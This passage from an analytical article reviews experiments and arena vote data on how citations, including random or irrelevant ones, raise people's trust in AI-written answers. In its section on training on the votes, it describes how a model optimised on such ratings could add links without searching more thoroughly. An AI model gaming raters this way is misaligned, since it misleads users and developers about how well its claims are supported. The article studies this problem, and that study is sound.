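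Ding and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. GPT-4 wrote each answer without using the cited pages. The software then searched Google for the answer's text and attached the top result or the top five. The researchers call these citations valid, but they don't report checking whether the pages supported the answers, so "relevant" is a safer word. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the software replaced these links with ones found for earlier participants' questions.

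Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over it. Until then, an answer with random citations looked the same as one with relevant citations.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (1–10) | Participants who hovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

Participants trusted the answers quite a lot even without citations. One citation raised trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues had expected five to do better, and suggest that a single citation may be enough to satisfy people. Ratings also had little room left to rise on the scale.

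Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). More people hovered when there were five citations, although a row of five numbers is also easier to brush with the mouse by accident. Men, liberals and people in cities hovered more often. The rate didn't change noticeably over the ten questions, so participants were not simply checking the first few answers and then stopping.

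### What the random citations did

According to the paper's abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random. Readers can use the supplementary tables to examine three separate claims in more detail: that people trust answers with random citations more than answers with none, that they trust them less than answers with relevant citations, and that random citations don't increase trust once someone has checked them.

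Ding and colleagues never directly tested whether random citations beat none. Their regression, which adjusts for demographics, gives +0.394 points for having citations and −0.268 if the citations are random. The net gain from random citations is therefore:

$$0.394 - 0.268 = 0.126$$

The paper doesn't report whether the 0.126 gain from random citations differs reliably from zero. The unadjusted averages suggest a larger gain. Cited answers of both kinds together averaged 8.14, which is 0.41 above uncited ones, while the regression implies an average gain of about 0.28. Combining the unadjusted average with the 0.268 gap between the two kinds puts the gain from random citations at about 0.26. The ratings are public, so someone could test that gain directly.

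The experiment's design is better evidence for the claim. Participants who didn't hover over the citations couldn't tell random ones from relevant ones, so if citation markers raise the trust of people who don't check them, random markers must do so too. Participants didn't check the citations in about nine in ten cited answers.

That makes it hard to explain why people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. If the whole 0.268 gap came from the 9.8% of answers where someone hovered, hovering would have had to lower trust in each of those answers by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Seeing an irrelevant address might also have made participants suspicious of later answers, but Ding and colleagues compared ratings of the three questions before a hover with the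 three after it and found no drop. Much of the gap is probably a chance difference between the two groups of participants.

Finally, answers with random citations that participants checked scored no higher than answers without citations, with averages of 7.55 and 7.73 (p = 0.38). The test result implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.6 points below to 0.2 above, so the usual gain of about 0.4 is unlikely for these answers. This doesn't show that seeing the bad address removed the gain, because participants chose when to hover and may have hovered over answers they already doubted.

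The same problem affects the broader finding that participants gave lower ratings to answers they checked. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which sounds as if checking lowered their trust. People may instead have checked because they already doubted the answer, or an unfamiliar subject may have made them both doubt and check. "Checking" also meant only hovering over a citation. An address can reveal that a page is about something else, but a reader needs to read the page to apply the "according to" test.

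Participants hovered less when the citations were random, although they couldn't have known this beforehand. Perhaps people who saw one irrelevant address didn't check the other four, or perhaps this too was a chance difference between the groups.

### One bad link in an answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment and registered its design in advance. Their 4,927 participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine answers, which Google's AI Overviews had produced in January 2024. Five were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control increases or reduces crime. The others covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

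One group of 814 people saw the answers without links, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable links. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was on seven-point scales. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the one for bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with an interested friend.

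Links raised the trust score by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. The effect on trust is small, as if one participant in eleven had scored each answer a full point higher. Relative to how much ratings varied, it is less than half the size of the effect Ding and colleagues found.

The effect is also less certain than the main regression's standard error of 0.020 suggests, because that regression treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times and counted how often an effect this large appeared by chance. The result was p = 0.030, which corresponds to a standard error about twice as large as the regression's.

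The regression in Ding and colleagues has the same weakness, since each person gave ten ratings. If its standard errors also doubled, the effect of having citations would still be statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference between random and relevant citations would not.

To test bad links, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, replacing one link in each. The new link was broken in five answers and led to a working but irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the group with links saw the faulty version of three answers. They trusted the faulty versions 0.021 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

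The estimate for broken links alone was also −0.021, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so broken links can't have made much difference. The estimate for irrelevant pages was −0.009, but its margin of error was about 0.13 because it rests on only two answers. An irrelevant page could therefore have cancelled the whole gain from links without the researchers detecting the effect. They also replaced only one link per answer, so we can't tell how people would react if every source were bad.

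Participants spent the most time on the first answer, so they had the best chance of noticing a bad link there. But people whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer or the full set of answers significantly less. Li and Aral found no evidence that participants noticed the bad links.

### Links to a page about deflation

The other two answers had no second version because Google's originals were already wrong. The vaccine answer stated that a booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article gave a much wider age range. The inflation answer included ways to fight deflation, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

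Inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly increased trust, even though a reader who opened the linked deflation article could have spotted the answer's mistake from the title. This is only one answer, but it is the clearest case in either experiment of links raising trust in a false claim.

The other two topics were jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. Links had no significant effect on trust in the answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. A separate test suggests that the effect on trust varied between topics by more than chance. That test was needed because, with nine topics, some would probably fall short of significance even if the true effect were the same for all of them. Links may change trust less on gun control and immigration because people may have firmer views about them than about police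 oversight, but nine topics are too few to test that.

Links increased trust more among people with less education, people who worked outside technology, and Democrats compared with Republicans. Li and Aral also name people with little experience of AI in their conclusion, but they found no significant difference by how often people used AI. In the other experiment, liberals were more likely to hover over citations. People who are more inclined to check may therefore also be more easily reassured by a citation they haven't checked, though the two studies used different participants and measures.

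### Clicks and seconds

Participants who had links made 0.33 more clicks per answer and spent 5.9 seconds longer on each answer. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the six rating scales, and the average was between eight and nine. If all the extra clicks went to sources, participants opened about one source for every three answers, which would be far more than people open in ordinary use.

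The click count is a poor measure of how often people opened sources. Four other groups, who saw no source links beside the answers, made 0.4 to 0.6 fewer clicks per answer than the group with plain AI answers, so something unrelated to sources can change the count by more than links did. The extra 5.9 seconds is an average, so it could come from many people glancing at the links or a few people reading a page. People spent most of the extra time on the first three answers. Faulty links had no clear effect on clicks or time.

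Li and Aral also found that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, and suggest that these people may have evaluated it less critically. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less, and trust explained only 0.1% of the variation in time. People may also read an answer faster because they already know the subject and can see that it is right.

### Why a bad citation mattered in only one experiment

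At face value, the two experiments disagree. Ding and colleagues found a penalty for random citations of 0.268 on a ten-point scale, or about 0.18 on Li and Aral's seven-point scale. Li and Aral's estimate of 0.021 is precise enough to rule out a penalty that large. Part of the disagreement probably comes from chance differences between the groups in the smaller experiment.

The bad citations also differed in how easy they were to spot. Someone who asks how far away the moon is, hovers over the citation and sees the address of a recipe site knows at once that something is wrong. A broken link can have a plausible address, so readers may discover the problem only when they click it. The number of bad citations differed too. A participant with five random citations per answer had fifty chances to notice one, while a participant in the larger experiment saw three bad links in total.

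Another part of the larger experiment supports the idea that visibility matters. One group saw a line below each answer giving the percentage of users who had supposedly found such information helpful. The software drew this number at random, from 65 to 95 for some answers and from 5 to 35 for others. Participants trusted answers with a low number 0.213 points less than answers with a high one, about ten times the difference that a bad link made. Everyone could see the percentages, which revealed nothing about the answers, but participants had to click a link to discover that it was broken.

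GopherCite's raters, who had the source text beside the answer, rarely accepted a random sentence as support. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers truthful notes about the sourcing or coverage of two competing answers. With the notes, the workers chose the better answer as more trustworthy in 165 of 300 comparisons, up from 84 without them. People seem able to use information about sources when it is in front of them, but they often don't look it up themselves.

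### Trust as not monitoring, and social proof

Ding and colleagues draw on two theories to explain why citations raise trust. One is that trusting something means relying on it without monitoring it, as when a customer leaves a car with a mechanic and doesn't watch the repair. If trust works this way, people should check an answer less often when they trust it, and the hovering data fit that.

This theory alone doesn't explain why a citation would increase trust. Ding and colleagues add that people find it reassuring to be able to check, whether or not they do. That can be sensible, because a garage that lets customers watch risks being caught if its work is poor, so its openness is some evidence of good work. But the risk exists only if some customers do watch. When almost nobody opens a source, a system can attach bad citations with little risk of being caught, and being able to check becomes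 weak evidence that the answer is sound.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, apply the same theory to doctors who use medical AI. They compare two doctors who check the system's output equally rarely. One has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed how it works with the engineers. The other is a technology enthusiast who has heard colleagues praise it or likes the interface. Only the experienced doctor has good reason to check so rarely. Click and hover rates likewise can't distinguish readers who have good grounds for trust from readers who have none.

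Ferrario and Loi also argue that explaining an AI's output doesn't justify checking it less. An explanation can help a doctor examine a suspicious result, but that examination is a form of monitoring. Similarly, a citation can help a reader check a claim, but its presence alone is a poor reason to skip the check.

The other theory is social proof, which means treating other people's behavior or approval as evidence of what is right. Ding and colleagues suggest that a citation works like an endorsement by the source. Readers who don't look at a random citation can assume an endorsement that doesn't exist, which would explain why random citations raise their trust. But if endorsements add up, five citations should have raised trust more than one did, and they didn't.

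The percentages in the larger experiment are a more direct test of social proof, because they supposedly showed what other users thought. If participants saw high and low numbers equally often, a high number raised trust by about 0.12 compared with no number, and a low one reduced it by about 0.09. So approval from other users raised trust about as much as links did. That makes social proof a plausible explanation for why citations raise trust, but it doesn't show that citations and approval work in the same way.

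A simpler explanation is that people have learned from encyclopedias, journalism and school that writers who give sources tend to be more careful. Neither experiment can separate this explanation from the other two. Researchers could do so by varying who the source is, or by telling participants whether anyone had checked the citations.

### Average trust and telling good from bad

Trusting cited answers more than uncited ones can be reasonable. A system that searches the web may well be right more often than one that writes from memory, and a reader who has noticed this should trust its answers more. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. As Ferrario and Loi explain the distinction, trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by making a system more or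 less trustworthy and measuring whether people's trust changes with it.

For citations, this means measuring two quantities. Let $T_0$ be average trust in answers without citations, $T_g$ in answers with good citations, and $T_b$ in answers with bad ones, and let $b$ be the share of cited answers whose citations are bad:

$$\text{average gain} = (1-b)\,T_g + b\,T_b - T_0, \qquad \text{discrimination} = T_g - T_b$$

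Readers can be right about the average accuracy of cited answers and still be misled. Suppose uncited answers are correct 80% of the time and cited answers 90%. Suppose also that four in five cited answers have good citations and are correct 96% of the time, while the rest have bad citations and are correct 66% of the time.

| Type of answer | Share correct | Confidence of a reader who never checks |
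|---|---|---|
| No citations | 80% | 80% |
| Good citations | 96% | 90% |
| Bad citations | 66% | 90% |

This reader's confidence in cited answers is exactly right on average. But a bad citation raises their confidence from 80% to 90% when it should lower it to 66%. If they checked the sources, they could be more confident in most cited answers and more careful with the rest.

In the larger experiment, the average gain was 0.091 and discrimination was 0.021, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the smaller one, the average gain was about 0.4 and discrimination was 0.268, though much of that discrimination is probably due to chance. Both experiments are therefore better evidence that citations raise trust than that people can tell good citations from bad ones.

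Neither experiment deliberately varied whether the answers were true. GPT-4 wrote its answers before the software attached any links, so random citations didn't make them less accurate. A participant who already knew the distance to the moon could ignore the citation and be right to trust the answer. So the results don't show how often citations lead people to believe something false. Other experiments have found that sources can make people rely less on wrong answers. It is also unclear how much more people should trust an answer because it has citations, since AI Overviews on health questions did about as well without sources as with them.

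Raters who barely distinguish good citations from bad ones are a problem for a developer who trains a system on their ratings, even if their extra trust in cited answers is reasonable on average. If raters behaved like the participants in the larger experiment, adding links to an answer would raise its score by 0.091 points, while repairing a broken link would raise it by about 0.02, if at all.

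## Search Arena and the votes of ordinary users

Li and Aral's participants scored answers to questions the researchers had chosen. On Search Arena, a public website, people ask whatever they like, see answers from two AI models side by side, and vote for the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) publicly released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes that they gathered between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Answers with more citations won more often, and the advantage looked about the same whether the cited pages supported the claims or were irrelevant to them.

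### Two anonymous answers and one vote

Search Arena began as a tab on Chatbot Arena, an older site for comparing chatbots. The site hides which model wrote which answer. Each answer has clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references. At any point in the conversation, users can vote for one answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Nobody instructs them to open a source. They are both readers and raters, since they want the answers for their own purposes and their votes become preference data.

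The conversations came from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Users asked for a simple fact in only 19.3% of the prompts. In the rest, they asked for things like summaries, analyses, product recommendations or help with software. The 13 models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and twelve of them could search the web. The other was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with search turned off, which the researchers included for comparison.

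Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons to check that users weren't voting at random. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random votes. If users and experts were equally good at picking the better answer and made independent mistakes, each would have picked it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could be from about 59% to 77%. The experts also couldn't know exactly what the user wanted, so some disagreement doesn't mean users were careless.

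Random votes would make any preference look weaker, so they can't explain why answers with more citations won. But the 68% agreement doesn't show that anyone judged the sources well, because an expert and a user who both like long answers full of references would also agree.

### From a coefficient to a chance of winning

Miroyan and colleagues analyzed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, but with a strength $\beta$ for each AI model in place of a score for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the group that started Chatbot Arena, explains how to add features of the answers themselves. With the number of citations $c$ as the only added feature, the model becomes:

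$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{1}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{c_A - c_B}{c_A + c_B}$$

Here $\sigma$ rescales the gap so that one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation, and $\gamma$ is the coefficient estimated from the votes. For citation count, $\gamma$ was 0.209. If two models are equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation more citations is expected to win $1/(1 + e^{-0.209})$, or about 55%, of the time. With two standard deviations more, it is expected to win about 60% of the time.

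The formula divides the difference in citations by the total, so one standard deviation doesn't correspond to a fixed number of citations. Six citations against four give the same value as three against two (0.2), while 20 against 18 give 0.05. Any number of citations against none gives a value of 1. The coefficient therefore combines the advantage of having more citations with the advantage of having any at all.

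OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources and ranked lowest. If they were also weaker in other ways, a simple count of wins would exaggerate the advantage of citations. Including $\beta$ prevents this mistake, because the added coefficient mostly reflects how votes vary with citations after allowing for each model's usual performance.

| Feature, one standard deviation higher than in the other answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
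|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, for simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations to irrelevant pages | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations to technology sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Citations to Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

### Longer answers have more citations

Longer answers usually make more claims, so they have more places for citations. If users like long answers, the number of citations will predict their votes even if they ignore the citation markers. LMSYS found a similar effect with bulleted and numbered lists, whose coefficient fell from 0.111 in a regression with only formatting features to 0.031 once length was included.

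The 0.209 for citations seems to come from a regression without length. In their appendix, Miroyan and colleagues do control for length, citation count and type of source together, but they report only how the models' scores change. How much the citation coefficient would shrink depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the gap in length and the gap in citations. Treating the two published coefficients as separate estimates, a rough correction is:

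$$\gamma_{\text{citations}} \approx \frac{0.209 - 0.334\rho}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The coefficient would fall to 0.12 with a correlation of 0.3, to 0.06 with a correlation of 0.5, and to zero with a correlation of about 0.63.

Two analyses suggest that citation count is associated with users' votes even after controlling for response length. LMArena, the organization behind the site, analyzed roughly the first 7,000 votes in April 2025. When it controlled for all features at once, only length and citation count were still statistically significant. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, entered length and citation count together for the full set of votes and found that both had significant positive coefficients.

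Neither analysis reports the size of the adjusted citation coefficient, but we can estimate a rough lower limit from the number of votes. With $n$ fairly even votes, the standard error of a coefficient like these is at least about $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.024 for 7,000 votes, so a significant coefficient would have to be at least about 0.05. When two answers are equally long, the one with one standard deviation more citations therefore probably has between a 51% and a 55% chance of winning.

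Yang also looked at 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. In this subset, citation count was no longer significant, but length still was. The smaller sample could explain this, because its margin of error is at least 0.10 and a coefficient of that size could easily go undetected. It may also be because the subset leaves out every comparison between an answer with citations and one without, where the difference is easiest to see. The preference may also depend on who votes, since Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that researchers tended to prefer fewer citations once length was controlled.

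### Better searches also produce more citations

The comparison is still observational after controlling for length. A system that searches thoroughly may cite more pages and also write a better answer, and users could be voting for the better answer. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and coverage may rise with citation count, and describe their results as correlations.

The researchers also ran two tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro that help separate the value of searching from the value of showing citations. On the ordinary Chatbot Arena page, they compared the version with search to the version without it, and turned off the search version's inline citations so that they wouldn't influence the vote. Users preferred the search version in 143 of 544 comparisons and the other version in 156, and the rest were ties. On factual questions, though, the search version won significantly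 more often. Its answers must have been better in ways users could see without citations, such as more precise dates and figures.

In the second test, the version without search competed on Search Arena against models that could search and cite sources. It had no citations, yet users preferred its answer in 90 of the 216 votes that weren't ties, or 42%. The version with search won about 67% of its comparisons, although the two versions' opponents weren't matched. The lower rate without search could be due to missing information, missing citations or both.

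Citation style is the only feature of citations that the site randomized. It showed some answers with their provider's own style and others in a standard format. In LMArena's early analysis, the standard format had a coefficient of 0.044, which corresponds to about a 51% chance of winning. In the larger study, style had no significant effect. Neither analysis tested the effect of randomly removing citations or adding bad ones, as the two trust experiments did.

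### Labeling the citations

To find out whether users reward accurate citations, Miroyan and colleagues needed to know which citations supported their claims. They did this in five steps:

1. They sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, such as factual questions, recommendations and analyses.
2. They downloaded the cited pages, using video transcripts for some sites and dropping conversations whose pages they couldn't retrieve. This left 780 conversations and over 20,000 documents.
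3. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page it cited.
4. The same model read each page and labeled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
5. The researchers counted the three labels in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, both statistically significant. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. In their poster for a 2026 conference, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users are "not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for scientific questions, repeats the finding as a preference for more citations "regardless of attribution quality".

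The results show that answers with more irrelevant citations weren't losing votes overall, as one would expect if users seldom opened the sources. In a blog post about the study, King, Miroyan and Wu write that references make answers feel credible even if users don't click them, but they report no data on clicks. The nearly equal coefficients are weak evidence that users value the two kinds of citation equally.

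### Why 0.285 and 0.273 may hide a difference

With only 780 conversations, the estimates are imprecise. Even if every conversation ended in a clear vote, the standard error of each coefficient would be at least 0.07. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.14 to 0.43 for supporting citations and from about 0.13 to 0.41 for irrelevant ones. The two coefficients differ by 0.012, with a margin of error of at least 0.20. True values of 0.38 for supporting citations and 0.17 for irrelevant ones would fit the data, which would mean users reward supporting citations about twice as strongly as irrelevant ones.

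The same problem affects citations that contradict their claims. Such citations are probably uncommon, as contradicted claims were in the spring 2026 audit of AI Overviews. Users may penalize them when they notice the contradiction, but a sample this small could easily miss the effect.

Length is another problem, because longer answers tend to have more citations of both kinds. The researchers don't mention controlling for length in this part of the analysis. If users liked long answers and ignored citations, both coefficients would still be positive. Even if an irrelevant citation slightly annoyed users, its coefficient could be positive if it usually came with an extra paragraph that they liked.

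The two coefficients are also hard to compare because each describes a standard deviation of its own count, and those standard deviations may represent different numbers of citations. If one standard deviation meant four extra supporting citations but only two extra irrelevant ones, each irrelevant citation would be associated with nearly twice as large an advantage as each supporting one. If the numbers were reversed, supporting citations would have the larger advantage.

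Mistakes by the labeling model would make the two kinds of citation look more alike than they are. If a share $s$ of the "support" labels is correct, and a share $m$ of the "irrelevant" labels belongs to citations that support their claims, the measured difference in value is roughly $s - m$ times the real one. If $s$ were 90% and $m$ were 40%, the measured difference would be about half the real one. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the researchers give no error rate.

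The instructions also left a gap by telling the model to answer "irrelevant" only if the claim was completely irrelevant to the page. A page about the right subject that never mentions the claim fits none of the three labels, but the model had to choose one anyway. *Cited but Not Verified* found that this kind of failure is common in research reports. If Gemini labeled many such citations as support, the "supporting" group contained many bad citations.

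A better test would compare answers with the same length and number of citations to see whether the one with the larger share of supporting citations wins more often. A good chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.1 would require roughly 3,100 clear votes on answers with labeled citations, about four times as many as the study had. The released data contain enough votes, so the main obstacles are retrieving the cited pages and paying for a model to label the citations.

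### Small preferences among kinds of source

Users also seemed to prefer some kinds of source to others. With the total number of citations controlled, answers did slightly better when they cited technology sites (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). A one-standard-deviation increase in citations to any of these sources changes the chance of winning by no more than two percentage points.

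Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. In one example, a user who asked about sports news rejected an answer based on Wikipedia in favor of one that had more recent information and cited a news outlet's sports pages. That user may have disliked the outdated answer without looking at its source. Answers that cite Wikipedia could therefore win slightly less often even if users pay no attention to citations.

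The categories are also broad. The researchers sorted sites by web address, so wikiHow counted as Wikipedia, and any address containing "blog" counted as a community site, whoever wrote it. The preferences weren't stable. In LMArena's early analysis, only YouTube and community sites had significant positive coefficients, and neither was significant once the analysis controlled for length and citation count.

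Yang tested whether users cared about the political leaning or quality of cited news outlets and found no significant effect of either. The test used the same 1,534 comparisons, so it could have missed preferences as small as the one against Wikipedia. Users also had few chances to reject a poor outlet, because about 90% or more of the rated news citations went to outlets rated high-quality.

### Training on the votes

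A reward model trained on these votes can learn to favor citations whether users like the citations themselves or the longer answers that contain them. In their poster, Miroyan and colleagues give Olmo 3, an open language model, as an example of a model trained on Search Arena data, though developers can train on the conversations without using the votes. The site has kept collecting votes and had 122,219 by 17 December 2025 (LMArena, *Search Arena*, 2025).

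Training could make citations a less useful clue to how thorough an answer is. In the votes from spring 2025, an answer with many citations may often have been the more thorough one. A model trained to earn a higher score could add links without searching more thoroughly. Li and Aral added links to unchanged answers and found only a small increase in trust, so users would probably value the extra links less than the 0.209 suggests. The reward model would keep rewarding those links at the old rate until it was trained on newer votes.

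LMArena has tried adjusting its rankings for length, citation count and type of source. In its early analysis, this lowered the scores of the top six models. Controlling for citation count alone left more models sharing the same rank. Adjusting for citation count makes it harder for developers to climb the rankings by adding links. But it treats supporting and irrelevant citations alike, so it can remove credit a model earned by finding evidence for more of its claims, and it gives no extra credit for replacing a bad citation with a good one.

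## Researchers as raters, and model judges that cannot open sources

Search Arena's users seemed to reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Researchers on SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, instead tended to favor answers with supporting citations and reject answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones.

### Two answers from the same 30 passages

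SciArena collected 20,832 votes in its first eight months. It began with 102 researchers, mostly doctoral students, in fields from optical engineering to history. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The public could also vote, but the site screened out people whose voting looked anomalous.

For each question, software searched an index of scientific papers and selected 30 passages. Two models received the same passages, and each wrote an answer that cited the papers it used. Another model then removed formatting such as bold text and moved the citations to the ends of sentences. Voters saw citations by author and year, such as "Wei et al. 2023". Because both models worked from the same passages, neither answer could win through better searching. Better searching may explain part of the advantage of heavily cited answers on Search Arena.

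*SciArena* reports a coefficient of 0.039 for citation count, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena. Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 51% of the time on SciArena and 55% on Search Arena. The preference for longer answers was also weaker on SciArena, with a coefficient of 0.141.

To test whether the quality of citations mattered, the researchers who run the site sampled 3,000 votes. OpenAI's o4-mini compared each answer with the text of its cited sources and labeled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The researchers combined the last two labels, counted the citations of each kind in every answer, and added the counts to the regression. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones. An increase of one standard deviation in supporting citations would raise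 an answer's chance of winning to about 54%, and the same increase in irrelevant or contradicting citations would lower it to about 46%.

This is stronger evidence than Search Arena's nearly equal coefficients. The two coefficients here differ by 0.309, and with 3,000 votes the margin of error on that difference is probably not much more than 0.10. A preference for long answers can't explain the difference either, because it would push both coefficients up, and one is negative. The small coefficient for total citations also makes sense if good citations gain votes and bad ones lose them, because the two effects partly cancel.

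The votes don't show that the researchers checked the citations. A claim that misreports a paper is often false, and someone who knows the field may reject it without looking at the source. One of SciArena's own examples contains a difference that a voter could miss. Two models described the same study of how children learn words with several meanings. Claude Opus 4 wrote that the growth in these words slowed at about 31 months of age, while OpenAI's o3 put the slowdown near 32 months. The accompanying analysis says o3 explained the study in more detail but doesn't mention the different ages. Both may be fair roundings of the same number, but a voter would have to open the paper to find out.

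### Fewer citations, more varied sources

Hou and colleagues reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in August 2026. They kept only those in which both answers had citations and the voter picked a winner. They also separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, which they measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer scores 2 if it cites four papers once each, 1 if it cites two papers twice each, and 0 if it cites a single paper four times.

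Their regression predicts each vote from the differences between the two answers:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{1 - P(\text{A wins})} = X\beta + Zu$$

$X$ contains the differences between the two answers in citation count, variety of sources, age of the cited papers, length, and content that the other answer lacks. The effects $\beta$ are the same for all comparisons. The term $Zu$ adjusts for the models that wrote the answers, the subject, and the type of question, since some models may do better in some fields.

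An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). An answer with one standard deviation more variety was 1.8 points more likely to win, though this result was barely statistically significant. Length and the age of the cited papers had no clear effect.

The negative effect of citation count may not contradict the small positive coefficient in *SciArena*, because Hou and colleagues held length and variety of sources constant and the earlier analysis apparently did not. Citing a new paper usually increases both the number of citations and the variety of sources, while citing the same paper again increases only the number. The researchers may therefore have disliked repeated citations more than extra sources.

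That preference could work against citation recall. If five sentences in an answer rely on one paper, each needs its own citation to count as supported. A rater who finds the repetition tiresome may prefer an answer that cites the paper once and leaves the other four sentences uncited.

The other 169 comparisons that Hou and colleagues analyzed came from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The 31 annotators, nearly all doctoral students, worked in eight fields and compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They too preferred fewer citations (−6.5 points) and more varied sources (+11.7 points). They strongly favored longer answers, perhaps because they also had to score how well each answer covered a list of expected points.

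These answers used numbered citations and a reference list, which sometimes didn't match. An answer might cite source 7 when the list had only six entries, or list a paper that it never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Raters could see the mismatches without opening any papers, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked whether the papers supported the claims.

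The penalty may not be entirely due to the mismatches, because the regression for this data set didn't control for which of the two models wrote each answer. If one model made more mismatches and was also worse in other ways, raters' general dislike of its answers would look like a penalty for mismatches. The estimates are also rough, since there were only 169 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the mismatch penalty runs from 3 to 17 points.

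### Why researchers voted differently

Access to the sources can't explain the difference by itself. According to Hou and colleagues, raters in both scientific data sets could look at the cited papers. Search Arena's users could click on their citations too. The researchers who rated answers may have opened sources more often, but neither SciArena nor ResearchQA seems to have recorded how often they did.

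The closest records come from people using a research assistant for their own work. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analyzed logs from two Allen Institute for AI tools, including ScholarQA, whose search method SciArena adapted. Clicking a citation in ScholarQA opens a card with excerpts from the paper. People engaged more with the citations as they gained experience with the tools. But the logs contain only about 1.7 actions per query, including expanding a section or giving a thumbs-up, so most citations probably went unopened. These people also had a reason to read the papers, which a rater may not have.

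Author-year citations could help specialists, who may recognize a paper from "Wei et al. 2023" and remember what it found. But ResearchQA's raters saw numbered citations and also preferred fewer citations and more varied sources, so those preferences don't depend on the author-year format. The format may still have helped SciArena's voters tell good citations from bad ones. ResearchQA's data can't show whether it did, because nobody has labeled which of its citations support their claims. Specialists could also have recognized papers from the titles in ResearchQA's reference lists.

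Expertise and the task are even harder to separate, because researchers and ordinary users never voted on the same answers. SciArena's models chose their citations from passages the software had already picked as relevant, and Search Arena's larger coefficient also includes the advantage of having any citations at all. Some of the gap between 0.209 and 0.039 would therefore probably remain even if the same people voted on both sites. Showing SciArena's answers to ordinary users would test the effect of expertise, and hiding the author names from half the researchers would test the effect of recognizing a paper.

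Even experts may not consider citations much when they give an overall vote. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues had five experts rank research reports in sets of three by personal preference, which took 45–50 minutes per set. Separately, the experts chose five to eight central claims from each report and checked them against the cited evidence. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are useful for ranking systems, but that measuring something specific, such as citation support, requires asking raters about it directly.

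### Four judges that saw only the answers

Expert raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use model judges instead. These judges agree with experts less often than experts agree with each other. The best judge tested in SciArena, o3, picked the same answer as the researchers in 65.1% of 2,000 comparisons, where guessing would have given 50%. In a separate check, pairs of researchers agreed 82% of the time. In ResearchQA, judges based on GPT models agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, compared with 84% agreement between annotators.

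Hou and colleagues gave the two sets of comparisons to four open models. Three were general-purpose, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, had been trained as a reward model. The instructions were to consider "appropriate use of citations", but the judges saw only the question and the two answers. They could compare an answer's claims with what they had learned about a paper in training, but not with the paper itself.

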